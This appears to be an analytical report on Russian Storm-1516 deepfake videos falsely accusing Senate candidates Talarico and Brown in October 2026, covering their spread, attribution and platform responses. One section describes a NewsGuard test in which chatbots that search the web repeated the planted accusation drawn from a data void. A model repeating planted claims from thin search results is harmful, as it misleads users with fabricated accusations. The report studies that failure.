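Whoever ran the account set it up in September. Austin (2026) summarises a New York Times report in *Russian Group Was Behind AI-Generated Video of Man Falsely Accusing James Talarico* and writes that the account was "recreated" that month, which could mean someone revived or renamed an older one.

After the account posted the videos, about fifteen "marketing bots" reposted them, according to Sellers. Larger political accounts then reposted them too, including one with more than 185,000 followers. Sellers doesn't say outright who counted the bots, but it was most likely Darren Linvill, since the figure comes right after a sentence about his study of how the material spread. Graphika and NBC News also reported on the videos that week, but neither seems to be the source of the number.

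Shalev adds that the fifteen bots shared the post "at once", without giving a source. Sellers does not include this detail. The actual times would be useful, because fifteen reposts within a few seconds would be good evidence that one person or program controlled the accounts, and much stronger evidence than reposts spread over an afternoon.

Marketing bots are automated accounts that normally promote products or other people's posts for money. If the description is right, the operators may have hired them. Such accounts rarely have many real followers, so their reposts would have reached few people directly. They could still have helped, because X's main feed ranks posts partly by predicted engagement, which early reposts can raise. Reposts also make an unknown account look more popular to visitors.

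NPR reported that large accounts first shared the video about twelve hours after the original post, which would be around 10 p.m. in Texas. By the next morning, the story had spread beyond Texas politics. Austin reproduces a post from 3:03 p.m. UTC on October 21, almost exactly a day after the first one, in which a user with Iran's state emblem in his display name presented the video as genuine.

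These later users need not have been working with the operation. Some may have been paid, as the man behind the AlphaFox account was in 2024, but partisans have their own reasons to share damaging stories about opponents. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) lists Vice President JD Vance, Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. among those who have shared false stories from Storm-1516 or another Russian network. According to the article, there is no known public evidence that the operation has been in touch with Donald Trump's campaign or any Republican organisation.

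### The first hours of the Brown clip

The Brown clip, a fake newscast, first appeared on October 26 at 6:58 p.m. UTC (2:58 p.m. in Ohio) on @X_Global_tv, an account whose name sounds like a broadcaster's. Lead Stories' *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report* (2026) compares this post with one from a second account at 2:35 a.m. UTC on October 27. That was 10:35 p.m. on October 26 in Ohio, so reports can correctly date the two posts to the same day or to different days, depending on the time zone they use.

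The second post came seven hours and 37 minutes after the first. Lead Stories doesn't give either account's follower count or say whether the second user found the clip on @X_Global_tv or elsewhere. Its fact-checkers started with the second post and worked back to the first, so the second was evidently easy to find.

The Gnida Project, an anonymous group that tracks Russian influence operations, attributed the clip to Storm-1516 in a post on X. The post went up at 10:16 p.m. UTC on October 26, judging by its ID number. That was a little over three hours after the clip appeared and more than four hours before the second account shared it. The second user may or may not have seen the post before sharing the clip.

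X later suspended both accounts that first posted the fakes, but copies remained. Some copies still online on October 27 had hundreds of shares, according to the Associated Press story carried by MPR News.

### How many views the videos had

Three figures circulated for Talarico. Sellers attributes the lowest, 500,000, to Straight Arrow News. YAC News attributes the next, 850,000, to the threat intelligence company Alethea, which gave it to The New York Times. The highest, 1.3 million, comes from NBC News, as cited in Meduza's *Deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026).

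| Views | What the figure covers | Date | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500,000 | Posts spreading the accusation | By Wednesday, October 21 | Straight Arrow News, cited by Sellers |
| More than 850,000 | Both videos | First 24 hours, to the morning of October 21 | Alethea, cited by YAC News |
| More than 1.3 million | One post | By October 23 | NBC News, cited by Meduza |

The Straight Arrow News and Alethea figures may not cover the same posts. The first 24 hours ended at about 10 a.m. in Texas on Wednesday. If Straight Arrow News took its count that afternoon, its lower figure must cover fewer posts than Alethea's. If it took the count early in the morning, the two figures could show the same rise at different times.

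The largest figure, 1.3 million views, covers only one post, which was more likely a copy on a larger account than the original. X suspended the Lewis account after about a day, by which time Alethea had counted some 850,000 views, so the original had little time to gain another 450,000. The three figures probably overlap, so their sum of 2.65 million would count many views twice. The safest conclusion is that posts with the accusation had at least 1.3 million views in total within three days.

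The number of people who saw the videos is harder to establish. Under its long-standing definition, X counts a view whenever a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether in the feed, in search results or on a profile, even if the user scrolls past without reading the text or playing the video. Someone who sees the post on both a laptop and a phone adds two views. X counts video views separately, after about two seconds of playback. News reports seldom make clear which count they are quoting.

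The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* says more than 850,000 "people" watched the Talarico video on its first day, but Alethea's figure, as reported by YAC News, was for views. The number of people must have been lower, since some users will have seen several posts or the same post more than once. Many viewers will also have lived outside Texas, and some outside the United States.

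The only figures for the reach of the Brown claim are weak evidence because they come from Grok, the chatbot built into X. Unger (2026), in *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies*, asked Grok on October 27 how widely the claim had spread. Grok answered that four accounts spreading it had more than 3 million views between them, while two posts debunking it had about 5,000. Two days later, Grok put a NewsGuard post about the fabrication at around 350 views.

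Grok can search posts on X, but chatbots can get numbers wrong, and Unger neither names the four accounts nor reports checking their counts. The comparison is also lopsided, because it sets some of the most successful posts with the claim against two corrections on X and leaves out everyone who read the Associated Press story on a news site. The fake quite plausibly had many more views on X than the corrections did, but the figure of 3 million isn't reliable enough to list alongside Alethea's.

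### Whether bots inflated the counts

A correctly reported view count can still include fake views. Bloomberg published an investigation of inflated views on X four days before the Talarico videos appeared, and Meduza cites it in connection with Matryoshka's celebrity clips. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 such clips, which carried the CNN logo. At least eight posts containing them appeared on X on September 11 and 12.

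The clips Bloomberg reported on stopped getting views completely after the first hour, and hardly anyone liked or reposted them, which indicated that the views were fake. Views of a post that people are sharing normally slow down over hours or days, and when 200,000 real people see a shocking video, at least a few hundred usually react.

Nobody appears to have published the same test for the Talarico or Brown videos. What is known of their spread differs from the pattern Bloomberg described. Twelve hours after the first Talarico post, when a clip with inflated views would long since have stopped spreading, large accounts joined in, and copies of the videos collected hundreds of shares. But the fifteen marketing bots suggest that someone bought or faked part of the early activity, and an operator who pays for reposts could also pay for views. The same post can have both real and fake views,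 and a few hundred thousand bought views might have first brought it to the attention of people with real followers.

X has hourly counts of views, likes and reposts that would do much to settle the question, but outsiders have only what they recorded before X took down the original posts.

### The chatbot test

The morning after the videos about Talarico appeared, NewsGuard asked several chatbots whether he had been accused of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above its search results. Jessica Brandt, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes the test in the Council's article.

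AI Overview also listed sources for its answer, but they did not mention the matter. A reader who saw the links without opening them would have thought the claim had some support.

An account on X had accused Talarico the day before, so answering the question with a bare "no" would have puzzled anyone who had just watched the video. A good answer would have mentioned the video and said that it came from a month-old account and that no news organisation had confirmed any of it. The chatbots failed because they presented the accusation as information about Talarico rather than as something a stranger had posted.

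Brandt names three products that repeated the claim and says only some of the systems did so. She doesn't say how many systems NewsGuard tested or how many times it asked the question, so the result can't be turned into an error rate. Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot* does report such a rate from another NewsGuard audit, in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15 percent of tested cases. Such audits use many prompts about many false claims, including old ones that fact-checkers debunked long ago. The Talarico test covered one claim on its first full day, when a chatbot has the least information to draw on.

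### Why the chatbots had nothing better to repeat

Brandt attributes the failure to a data void, a subject on which so little reliable information exists online that searches return whatever someone has planted there. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term in 2018. Breaking news is a typical case because people start searching before reporters have found anything out.

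Reliable information was missing only about this accusation; there were plenty of reliable pages about Talarico himself. Lead Stories' fact-checkers searched Google News and Yahoo News for his name together with "former student" and "video" at about 6 p.m. UTC on October 21, nearly 27 hours after the first post. They found no matching report from any established outlet.

Brandt writes that the language models "absorbed" the planted claim. All three products can search the web, and the claim almost certainly reached them that way. When a user asks about a recent event, the system turns the question into a search, collects the pages or posts that match best, and passes their text to the language model, which writes an answer from it. The models can't have learned the claim in training, because training takes weeks or months and the video was a day old.

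On October 21, the only texts that matched a question about this accusation were the post and reactions to it. For an established news story, the search would have returned dozens of articles alongside the false version. A language model given several passages that repeat a claim, and none that dispute it, tends to repeat the claim too. The reposts may have contributed, because a dozen copies of one post can look like a dozen sources.

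That doesn't fully explain why AI Overview's links were irrelevant. The system may have taken the claim from a post and then cited ordinary articles about Talarico. Or it may have found nothing useful and based its answer on the wording of the question. Google could use its logs to distinguish between the two.

Rebuttals began to appear the same day. Graphika, Lead Stories and NewsGuard published their assessments on October 21, and The New York Times followed on October 22. Chatbots that search the web should then have started to find the rebuttals. However, NewsGuard's test covers only one point in time, and there seems to be no published repeat of it from later in the week.

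The closest comparison is Unger's exchange with Grok. He asked about the accusations against Brown after NewsGuard and the Gnida Project had published their findings, and Grok answered that Storm-1516 had fabricated them and that he shouldn't treat them as true. This is consistent with the earlier failure being mainly due to missing information, but it involved a different chatbot and a different claim, and one man's questions are weak evidence. Unger complained that the correct answer reached only people who already doubted the story enough to ask, and Grok told him that posting corrections across X wasn't its job.

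### Brandt's argument about authority

Brandt thinks the episode matters because AI has become a way to distribute propaganda as well as make it. She argues that Russian operations have had their greatest reach when they placed material in channels people already trusted. In 2016 they used an invented writer to place articles on real alternative news sites. In 2020 they recruited freelance journalists who didn't know whom they were working for, and in 2024 they secretly paid well-known American influencers. Chatbots are the latest such channel, and they give a claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post".

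The argument about authority is persuasive. People know that anyone can post on X, and many will discount an accusation from an account they have never heard of. An answer from Google or Microsoft omits the account's name, age and low follower count, details that would have made a reader suspicious.

Her further claim, that chatbots help such content reach a much broader audience than social media ever could, has less evidence to support it. Nobody has published how many people asked these systems about the accusation. Most of those who did had probably heard it already, since it would otherwise be an odd question to ask about a Senate candidate. If so, the chatbots mainly confirmed the story for people who had seen it elsewhere. That is still harmful, because people who check a story are the ones a correction is most likely to reach. AI Overview could have spread the claim further, since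 it can appear to someone who only wanted ordinary search results. But NewsGuard asked about the accusation directly, so its test gives no reason to think that a general question about Talarico would have brought it up.

Brandt writes that it isn't clear whether Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots or benefited from them incidentally. She links to a 2025 study in which Maxim Alyukov and colleagues attributed chatbots' use of Kremlin material mostly to gaps in the available information rather than to deliberate seeding. The Talarico case fits this reading. An operator who wanted to fill search results would have done better with dozens of text articles, which CopyCop's websites could have supplied, than with two videos and a short post. In the last decade, search engines similarly returned Kremlin propaganda by accident on subjects that had little authoritative coverage.

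### The safeguards Google and Microsoft had announced

In September, about a month before the test, both companies had announced protections for the midterms. Microsoft acknowledged in its September 15 announcement that AI can struggle with election information, which changes fast and may be "incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context".

For the 2024 elections, Google set Gemini to decline most questions about candidates and voting and send users to its search engine instead. This made the chatbot less useful, and people complained that it refused harmless questions, but it couldn't repeat a false accusation when it declined to answer. Whatever limits applied in October 2026, they didn't stop Gemini from answering this question. Sending users to search would also have helped less than before, because AI Overview now appears at the top of the results and made the same mistake.

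Brandt wants chatbots to tell users when information on a subject is scarce or thinly sourced, as many search engines already do. This looks feasible for a case like Talarico's. The system would have to detect that every matching text was less than a day old and that none came from a news organisation, and both facts are available during the search. But it would also put warnings on true stories in their first hours, including real accusations that a local reporter has just broken.

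Google and Microsoft did not reply to NewsGuard's requests for comment, so it is unclear whether the September safeguards failed on questions of this kind or were never meant to cover them.

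## What ties the videos to Storm-1516 and to Russia

Attributing the October videos to Russia requires three judgements, each with a stated level of confidence: that one network released both the Brown and the Talarico fakes, that this network is Storm-1516, and that the Russian state directs it. The evidence that Storm-1516 released the videos is good, though stronger for the Talarico videos than for the Brown ones. Almost all the evidence that the Russian state directs Storm-1516 comes from 2024 and 2025, before any of these videos existed.

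### Accounts that had shared earlier fakes

Darren Linvill of Clemson University considers both fakes likely products of Storm-1516, according to an Associated Press story carried by MPR News. He says that accounts sharing the new material had also shared earlier Storm-1516 content. Nobody has published evidence that ties the two fakes directly to each other, such as a shared email address behind the accounts that first posted them.

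Such an overlap is useful to researchers because an audience takes time to build. An operation can discard the account that first posts a fake, but it has good reason to keep the accounts that spread its fakes to many followers. Researchers can therefore record who spread the old fakes and look for the same names when a new one appears.

The overlap is weaker evidence if the accounts belong to partisans who repost a lot. Someone who reposts every damaging story about Democrats will eventually share a Storm-1516 fake without knowing where it came from. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many accounts overlap and whether they posted the new videos before those became popular. The Associated Press story gives neither detail.

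For the Brown clip, anyone can check one of these accounts. Lead Stories began its fact check with a post by @ROYALMRBADNEWS, which shared the clip about seven and a half hours after it first appeared. The account also appears in *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026), which DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, published on September 17, more than five weeks before the Brown clip. The article covers four false stories that the operation spread about the Baltic states between July 30 and August 17. It reproduces three of the earliest posts from accounts affiliated with Storm-1516, two of them from @ROYALMRBADNEWS.

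This match is better evidence than ordinary overlap because the account had introduced earlier fakes, not just shared them once they were popular. DFRLab also labelled the account before the Brown clip existed, so nobody could have chosen it to fit the conclusion. Still, it is only one account, and it wasn't the first to post the clip. Whoever runs it could be an employee, a paid promoter or a sympathiser who watches the operation's other accounts. So the match is stronger evidence of how the clip spread than of who made it.

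### NewsGuard and the Gnida Project on the Brown clip

On October 27, NewsGuard wrote that the Brown clip "appears to be the handiwork" of Storm-1516, judging by its format and the way it spread. Lead Stories, which quotes the passage, calls this circumstantial evidence.

The pattern of spread is the more important of NewsGuard's two reasons, because Matryoshka also imitates news outlets. This reason probably overlaps with Linvill's evidence, since both concern the accounts that shared the clip.

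The Gnida Project named Storm-1516 a little over three hours after the first post. Its members may have been watching accounts they already suspected, which is a sensible way to catch a fake early, but they had little time for analysis. Because the members are anonymous, outsiders can't judge their expertise or interests, only the group's record and whether others reach the same conclusion. NewsGuard reached the same conclusion but cited the Gnida post in its report, so the two attributions aren't fully independent.

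Later articles add no evidence. Lead Stories relied on NewsGuard, and Newsroom America summarised Lead Stories, so the four sources that call the Brown clip Russian reflect at most two separate judgements.

### The higher confidence on Talarico

More research teams examined the Talarico videos, and at least one attributed them more firmly. Graphika concluded with high confidence on October 21 that Storm-1516 had made them, according to Shalev and YAC News. Meduza, citing NBC News, writes that researchers from Alethea and Clemson also identified a Russian network behind them. None of these articles gives a confidence level for Alethea. Sellers reports that the Gnida Project also attributed the videos to Storm-1516.

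Graphika has high confidence about who made the videos and thinks they are "very likely" deepfakes. American intelligence agencies, whose vocabulary many private analysts borrow, define these terms differently. "Very likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 95 percent, while "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. Judgements made with high confidence can still be wrong, as in 2002, when the same agencies had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes.

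Linvill may not have had a formal scale in mind when he said "likely", which sounds weaker than Graphika's "high confidence". He was also speaking about both fakes at once, and the Brown clip was only a day old.

The Talarico videos also have a much closer precedent, the 2024 fake about Tim Walz. Sellers quotes Linvill as saying, "The story is recycled." Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that Storm-1516 tried "almost exactly the same play" in the previous election. Hany Farid told the Associated Press that the Talarico video was consistent with earlier disinformation released close to an election. Farid's expertise is in how people make fake media, so his comments are better evidence on the use of AI than on who was responsible. All three describe a resemblance that an imitator could also have produced.

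The closest precedent for the Brown clip is a 2024 accusation against Kamala Harris from an invented San Francisco television station. The resemblance is looser because the Brown clip imitates a real station, Cleveland 19, and many forgers do that.

| Evidence for Storm-1516 | Brown | Talarico | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linvill: accounts that had shared earlier fakes | Yes | Yes | "Likely" |
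| @ROYALMRBADNEWS, which DFRLab had listed earlier | Yes | No | None, because neither DFRLab nor Lead Stories makes the match |
| NewsGuard: format and spread of the Brown clip | Yes | No | "Appears to be" |
| Gnida Project's attributions | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Graphika's assessment | No | Yes | High |
| Alethea's assessment | No | Yes | None reported |
| Close likeness to the Walz video | No | Yes | Not applicable |

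### Nobody has traced the Jackson clip

No named researcher appears to have attributed the fake newscast about Troy Jackson to Storm-1516. Newsroom America's roundup mentions a Russian operation in connection with the Brown clip but not the Jackson one.

YAC News blames Storm-1516 for the fakes about all three candidates, but for this it links to Graphika's analysis of the Talarico videos. That analysis is dated October 21, a week before the Jackson clip appeared, so it can't support the claim about Jackson.

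The Jackson clip looks like the work of the same people, given its timing, format and target. But the Associated Press had reported on the Brown fake the evening before, so an imitator could have copied it. A good first check would be to compare the accounts on DFRLab's list with those that first shared the Jackson clip.

### Could someone else have made them?

An imitator could have copied the Walz story, and the Brown clip needed little more than a voice generator and editing software. Copying the distribution would have been harder, because Storm-1516's usual promoters would have had to pick up the imitator's fakes early enough for researchers to notice.

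That could happen without any contact, because those promoters look for damaging stories about Democrats. Some also take money, and a paid promoter can have more than one client. The marketing bots that reposted the Talarico videos are also weak evidence, because more than one client can use them.

If an imitator made the Talarico videos, that imitator misled several research teams. This is unlikely but possible, because teams that work from similar lists of suspect accounts can make the same mistake. An imitator is a more serious possibility for the Brown clip, because fewer people examined it and the method is so easy. Storm-1516 is still the more probable source, mainly because of the accounts that shared the clip.

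No published evidence suggests that an American made the October videos. An American forger would have had an obvious motive, since control of the Senate was at stake, and the National Republican Senatorial Committee had already made a deepfake of Talarico that year, though it released the ad openly. But an American would have been far more likely to face a lawsuit or prosecution than someone in Moscow. Storm-1516 could still have paid an American to help, as the man behind the AlphaFox account took money to post a fake in 2024.

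The videos could also have come from a different Russian operation. Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections*, published in September, describes fake accounts and manipulated media used against candidates in both countries, a description that would fit more than one group.

Journalists sometimes mix these groups up. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) attributes fake celebrity clips to organisations like Storm-1516, and later cites a Bloomberg investigation that attributes fake election videos to Matryoshka. Gordon also quotes Yuliia Dukach of the private intelligence company Molfar Intelligence, who says that Storm-1516 "has entered the game" with deepfakes of celebrities and candidates. Her remark supports the view that the operation was active in the midterms, but she doesn't discuss the Brown or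 Talarico videos in it.

### What governments have found about the GRU

The US Treasury has given the most detailed public account of state direction. On December 31, 2024, it sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank founded by the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin, and its director, Valery Korovin. According to the Treasury, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, directed Korovin and his staff to run influence operations against the 2024 presidential election.

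The Treasury also said the GRU paid for a server for generative AI tools, the upkeep of at least 100 websites and part of the rent on the apartment that housed the server. With its own server, the centre could avoid foreign hosting companies that might have blocked it. Some of the GRU's money went to facilitators in the United States.

The Treasury's announcement doesn't mention Storm-1516 by name, so the connection has to be inferred from its details. The fake news sites match CopyCop, the network run by John Mark Dougan that carries many of Storm-1516's stories. The Treasury also accused the centre of manipulating a video to make baseless accusations against an unnamed 2024 vice-presidential candidate. That description fits the Walz video, which US officials had already blamed on Russia. If it is the same video, the US government has linked a centre working for the GRU to the fake that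 the Talarico videos closely resemble.

In December 2025, Britain explicitly linked the same centre to Storm-1516, sanctioning it for coordinating support for the operation. Coordinating support is a looser relationship than running the operation, since the centre could have arranged money or websites for people who made the videos elsewhere. The centre's link to the GRU comes from the Treasury's findings.

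That same month, Germany's foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador, blamed Russia for Storm-1516's attempt to influence the 2025 federal election and said that the GRU supported the Moscow centre. The Russian embassy in Berlin rejected the accusations.

In a May 2025 report, VIGINUM described a more mixed group of people. It linked Storm-1516 to Dougan and to Project Lakhta, the influence organisation of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the mercenary leader who died in August 2023. It also named Yury Khoroshenky, a suspected officer of the GRU's Unit 29155, in connection with the operation's funding and coordination. Western governments blame that unit for sabotage and assassination attempts in Europe.

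The French agency concluded that Storm-1516 met the legal criteria for foreign digital interference. French law applies that term to foreign non-state groups as well as to states, so the conclusion doesn't by itself establish that the Russian government directs the group. The evidence about Khoroshenky addresses that question more directly.

Microsoft's public assessment is the least specific. In September 2024 it called Storm-1516 a Kremlin-aligned troll farm, which doesn't specify who pays or directs the group. Neither that description nor the group's newer name, Neva Flood, links it to the GRU.

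The evidence about Prigozhin's organisation is compatible with that about the GRU. YAC News cites an NBC News report that Storm-1516's video team probably works from an office in St Petersburg, where Prigozhin had his troll factory. Former Prigozhin staff could be making the videos there while the GRU pays for websites and servers through the centre in Moscow. Even then, it would be unclear how closely GRU officers supervise individual scripts.

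All these government findings concern activity before October 2026, so applying them to the new videos assumes that the arrangement continued. DFRLab found that the August 2026 campaign against the Baltic states showed patterns characteristic of activity attributed to the GRU, but the pattern it cites is the cloning of news outlets' websites and logos, which other Russian groups also do. No government appears to have published evidence that the GRU ordered or paid for the videos about Brown or Talarico.

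### The classified report

On October 21, Sen. Mark Warner and Rep. Jim Himes described a classified intelligence report they had received earlier that week on Russian activity in the midterms. Meduza, citing Politico, reports that it described Russian attempts to use AI to spread false stories and make voters doubt both particular candidates and the vote itself. American intelligence agencies had found no proven attempt to hack election systems or campaign networks.

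"Russia, similar to prior occasions, is going after Democrats," Warner told reporters. Sellers reports that Warner named Talarico and Sen. Jon Ossoff of Georgia as targets of AI-generated disinformation. Himes said the activity continued methods from earlier elections.

Warner's statement links Russia to attacks on Talarico, but he may not have meant the videos of the supposed former pupil. The videos appeared on a Tuesday, and the lawmakers spoke the next day about a report that analysts had quite possibly finished before the videos existed. Warner may have learned of them separately, or he may have meant earlier fakes about Talarico. The Brown clip came out five days after the lawmakers spoke, so the report can't have covered it. Neither man mentions Storm-1516 or the GRU in the remarks that Meduza and Sellers report.

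Both lawmakers are Democrats, so they had an interest in showing that Russia was attacking their party. But they also warned that Moscow could target Republicans who support Ukraine, which suggests they weren't only trying to help their own side. Republicans on the same committees could presumably have challenged a false account of the report. Voters couldn't check the account because the intelligence remained secret.

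### Russia's denials

The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the new videos. It has previously denied interfering in US elections. In November 2024, for example, it rejected as baseless an American accusation about a fake video of illegal voting in Georgia.

Such a denial is weak evidence because Moscow would have reason to issue it whether or not it was responsible. Earlier denials from Russia have also proved unreliable. Prigozhin long denied interfering in American elections, then said publicly in November 2022 that he had done so and would continue. He held no government post, so his admission didn't establish that the Kremlin had given him orders.

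### What is still unknown

Nobody has publicly identified the people who wrote, edited or posted either fake. X's records of the suspended accounts might help identify them, though a careful operator would have left little identifying information there. The programs that generated the voices and the face are also unknown, since the published Hive scores only estimate whether AI made the material.

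No order, payment record or internal message about these videos has become public. Evidence of this kind emerged in October 2024, when The Washington Post reported on documents from a European intelligence service that showed a GRU officer directing and paying Dougan. Similar documents about the October 2026 videos could show whether someone in Moscow chose Brown and Talarico or the operators picked them under a general assignment.

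There is no published evidence of contact between Storm-1516 and the campaigns of Jon Husted or Ken Paxton, or any other American campaign. Sellers and Shalev both discuss the Talarico videos alongside Elon Musk's heavy spending to defeat him, but a donor and a foreign operation can want the same candidate to lose without being in touch. Proof that the operators had paid an American to share the videos would not by itself connect them to a campaign.

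## What X, the television stations and the authorities did

X removed the posts that introduced the Talarico and Brown fakes and suspended both accounts. It doesn't publish removal times, but archived copies give a range for the first Talarico post. Lead Stories saved a copy at 4:54 p.m. UTC on October 21, nearly 26 hours after the post went up. On October 22, PolitiFact reported that the account had been suspended, in a fact check that Ravitch had copied by 10:40 p.m. UTC. The post was therefore up for about 26 to 55 hours.

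X removed the first Brown post faster, within 29 hours. It was already gone when the Associated Press story appeared on 95.5 WSB at 12:15 a.m. UTC on October 28. The Jackson newscast went up at 5:56 p.m. UTC that day, judging by the post's identification number, and was still online when Lead Stories published its fact check on October 29.

### Which rules the accounts broke

X suspended the users for violating its rules, according to an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, but the Associated Press didn't specify which rules. In the Talarico case, the rule against impersonation was enough to justify suspension. X also listed that account as created in Romania, according to NewsGuard, as cited by PolitiFact. This is odd for an account presented as belonging to a man from San Antonio, but it doesn't establish that the operator was in Romania, since software that hides a user's location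 can produce the same result.

X's rule on synthetic and manipulated media, inherited from Twitter, is more relevant to the Brown clip. Under the rule's long-standing form, X considers whether the material is significantly altered or fabricated, whether the post presents it deceptively, and whether it is likely to cause serious harm or widespread confusion on public issues. A fake newscast about a Senate candidate, posted as real news during early voting, meets all three criteria.

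X could also have relied on its Authenticity Policy, which covers spam and coordinated fake accounts. It had invoked that policy on October 14, six days before the first Talarico video, to suspend 13,000 accounts (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). X said the accounts belonged to networks linked to Iran, China and Russia that had targeted politicians "across the political spectrum", but didn't say how many were Russian. Before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it regularly published archives of posts from state-backed accounts it had removed, so outsiders could check its work, which they can't do with only a total.

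The sweep missed at least two important accounts. One, in Zyon Lewis's name, had existed since September but would have been hard to spot before it posted anything suspicious. The other, @ROYALMRBADNEWS, should have been easier to spot because DFRLab had publicly linked it to Storm-1516 on September 17. It was still active on October 27, when it shared the Brown clip. X may have disagreed with DFRLab, or it may have concluded that the account belonged to a real person who kept posting false stories, which a policy against fake accounts doesn't necessarily cover.

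Unger blames Musk for the spread of the Brown claim and points out that he had given about $445 million to groups financing Republican candidates in the midterms. That is a serious conflict of interest for the owner of a platform that moderates posts about those candidates. But X took down both first posts, and nobody has compared how quickly it did so with how quickly it acts on similar fakes about Republicans.

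### Labels and Community Notes

In 2024 X left the Walz video up, at least for a time. Six days after the video appeared, The Washington Times (2024) reported that it carried a label calling it manipulated media. The Associated Press and Lead Stories mention neither such a label nor a Community Note (a correction that users write and rate) on the October 2026 posts. Before the election, X had told users that they could request notes and report posts under a "civic integrity" option, and that in urgent cases it might label posts that broke its election rules.

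Community Notes are slow by design because X shows a note to everyone only after enough users rate it helpful, including users who have tended to disagree in their past ratings. This makes it harder for one political side to control the notes. It also means that some of a Senate candidate's opponents have to rate a note on a new accusation against him helpful before everyone can see it, while the post is spreading.

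Removing a post stops it from gaining more views, but people who have already seen it don't learn that it was false. A label can inform anyone who returns to the post or finds it through a link, but people can still watch the video. X could have combined the two approaches by replacing the video with a notice explaining why it was removed.

### Why copies stayed online

When X deletes a post, ordinary reposts of it disappear too, because a repost only points to the original. So removing the first Talarico post should also have removed the marketing bots' reposts, if the bots had used the repost button. A user who downloads a video and uploads it again creates a new post with its own file, which X has to find and remove separately.

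Copies of both fakes were still online on October 27. Web captures in Lead Stories' fact check of the Brown clip show that X had suspended the account that first posted it by 3:17 p.m. UTC on October 28. Eighteen minutes later, the @ROYALMRBADNEWS copy was still up after 37 hours.

Software can look for such copies by giving each video a digital fingerprint. The simplest kind, a cryptographic hash, is a short code computed from the exact contents of a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different code, so a hash can't identify a copy that has been shortened by half a second or saved at lower quality.

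A perceptual hash instead describes roughly what a picture looks like. Meta's open-source system PDQ, for example, reduces a picture to 256 bits. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of them, and Meta suggests treating pictures as copies if they differ in 31 or fewer. For a video, a program can compare hashes of many frames and do something similar with the sound. Compression or a small logo changes only a few bits, so the program still finds the copy. Heavy cropping, mirroring or filming the video off another screen may change too many.

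The best-known test of this technology came after the mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of them, about 80 percent, during upload. Up to 300,000 copies still reached the site before Facebook removed them. Facebook also found more than 800 visibly different versions of the video.

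Since 2023, X has had matching software that can show a Community Note about one video on other posts containing the same video. It could presumably use similar software to find copies of a fake it has already removed. The @ROYALMRBADNEWS copy suggests that X didn't do this automatically for the Brown clip, or that the software missed the copy.

The Brown clip opens with real footage from Cleveland 19, so matching software that compared only the first few seconds might have flagged the station's own broadcast. To avoid this, it would have to match the false voice-over or most of the clip. The software also can't distinguish a user who presents the fake as news from a journalist who shows it to debunk it, so someone would have to review the matches or let users appeal. Nor can matching catch the first upload of a new fake, so even a perfect fingerprint of the Brown clip would not have found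 the Jackson newscast two days later.

Suspending the accounts probably did the operation little harm, since Storm-1516 often discards an account after one story. X also suspended at least two accounts in 2024 for sharing another video attributed to the group, according to Cercone (2024) in *No, Wisconsin Trump voter wasn't assaulted; video is a Russian fake*.

### The stations and the campaigns

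WABI's general manager, Kim Petry, told Lead Stories by email that the station had asked X to remove the Jackson newscast, and advised viewers to check reports on the station's website and official accounts. There is no report of whether X agreed. The post was still up after the request, though possibly only a few hours later.

Cleveland 19 seems to have made no widely reported statement about the Brown clip. Viewers would have understood a plain denial from the station more easily than the fact-checkers' comparison of two transcripts.

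A station can confirm that it never aired a report, but it can't confirm that the accusation in the report is false. It also has to decide whether to correct the fake on air, since most of its viewers may never have seen the clip and a correction would introduce them to the story. If the clip hasn't spread far, a statement on the station's website and a reply to reporters are a sensible compromise, because they mainly reach people who are already asking about it.

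Talarico's campaign emailed PolitiFact its statement about "foreign bots" by October 22, and the Associated Press later published the same words. The statement doesn't name Russia or repeat the accusation. The Washington Times reported that the Harris campaign went further in 2024 and contacted the real former student to tell him it was investigating the Walz video.

The Associated Press quotes nobody from Brown's campaign. It also has no comment from either Republican opponent, Jon Husted or Ken Paxton, and doesn't say whether it asked them. A statement from an opponent could have helped, because his supporters were probably the most inclined to believe the fake, but it would have been unusual in the last week of a close race.

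### How fast the fact-checkers were

NewsGuard published its assessment of the Talarico videos within 28 hours of the first post. Lead Stories published its fact check later on October 21, with a link to a copy of NewsGuard's assessment saved at 6:45 p.m. UTC that day. PolitiFact followed on October 22 with a rating of "Pants on Fire", which it uses for the most blatant falsehoods.

The Gnida Project's first response to the Brown clip came sooner than the first response to the Talarico clip, but a full fact check took longer. NewsGuard published on October 27 and Lead Stories on October 28.

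| Fake | First post (UTC) | Early public rebuttal | Lead Stories' fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talarico videos | October 20, 3:10 p.m. | NewsGuard, within 28 hours | At least 27 hours 48 minutes later |
| Brown newscast | October 26, 6:58 p.m. | Gnida Project, after 3 hours 18 minutes | At least 49 hours 40 minutes later |
| Jackson newscast | October 28, 5:56 p.m. | WABI, on October 29 | At least 23 hours 24 minutes later |

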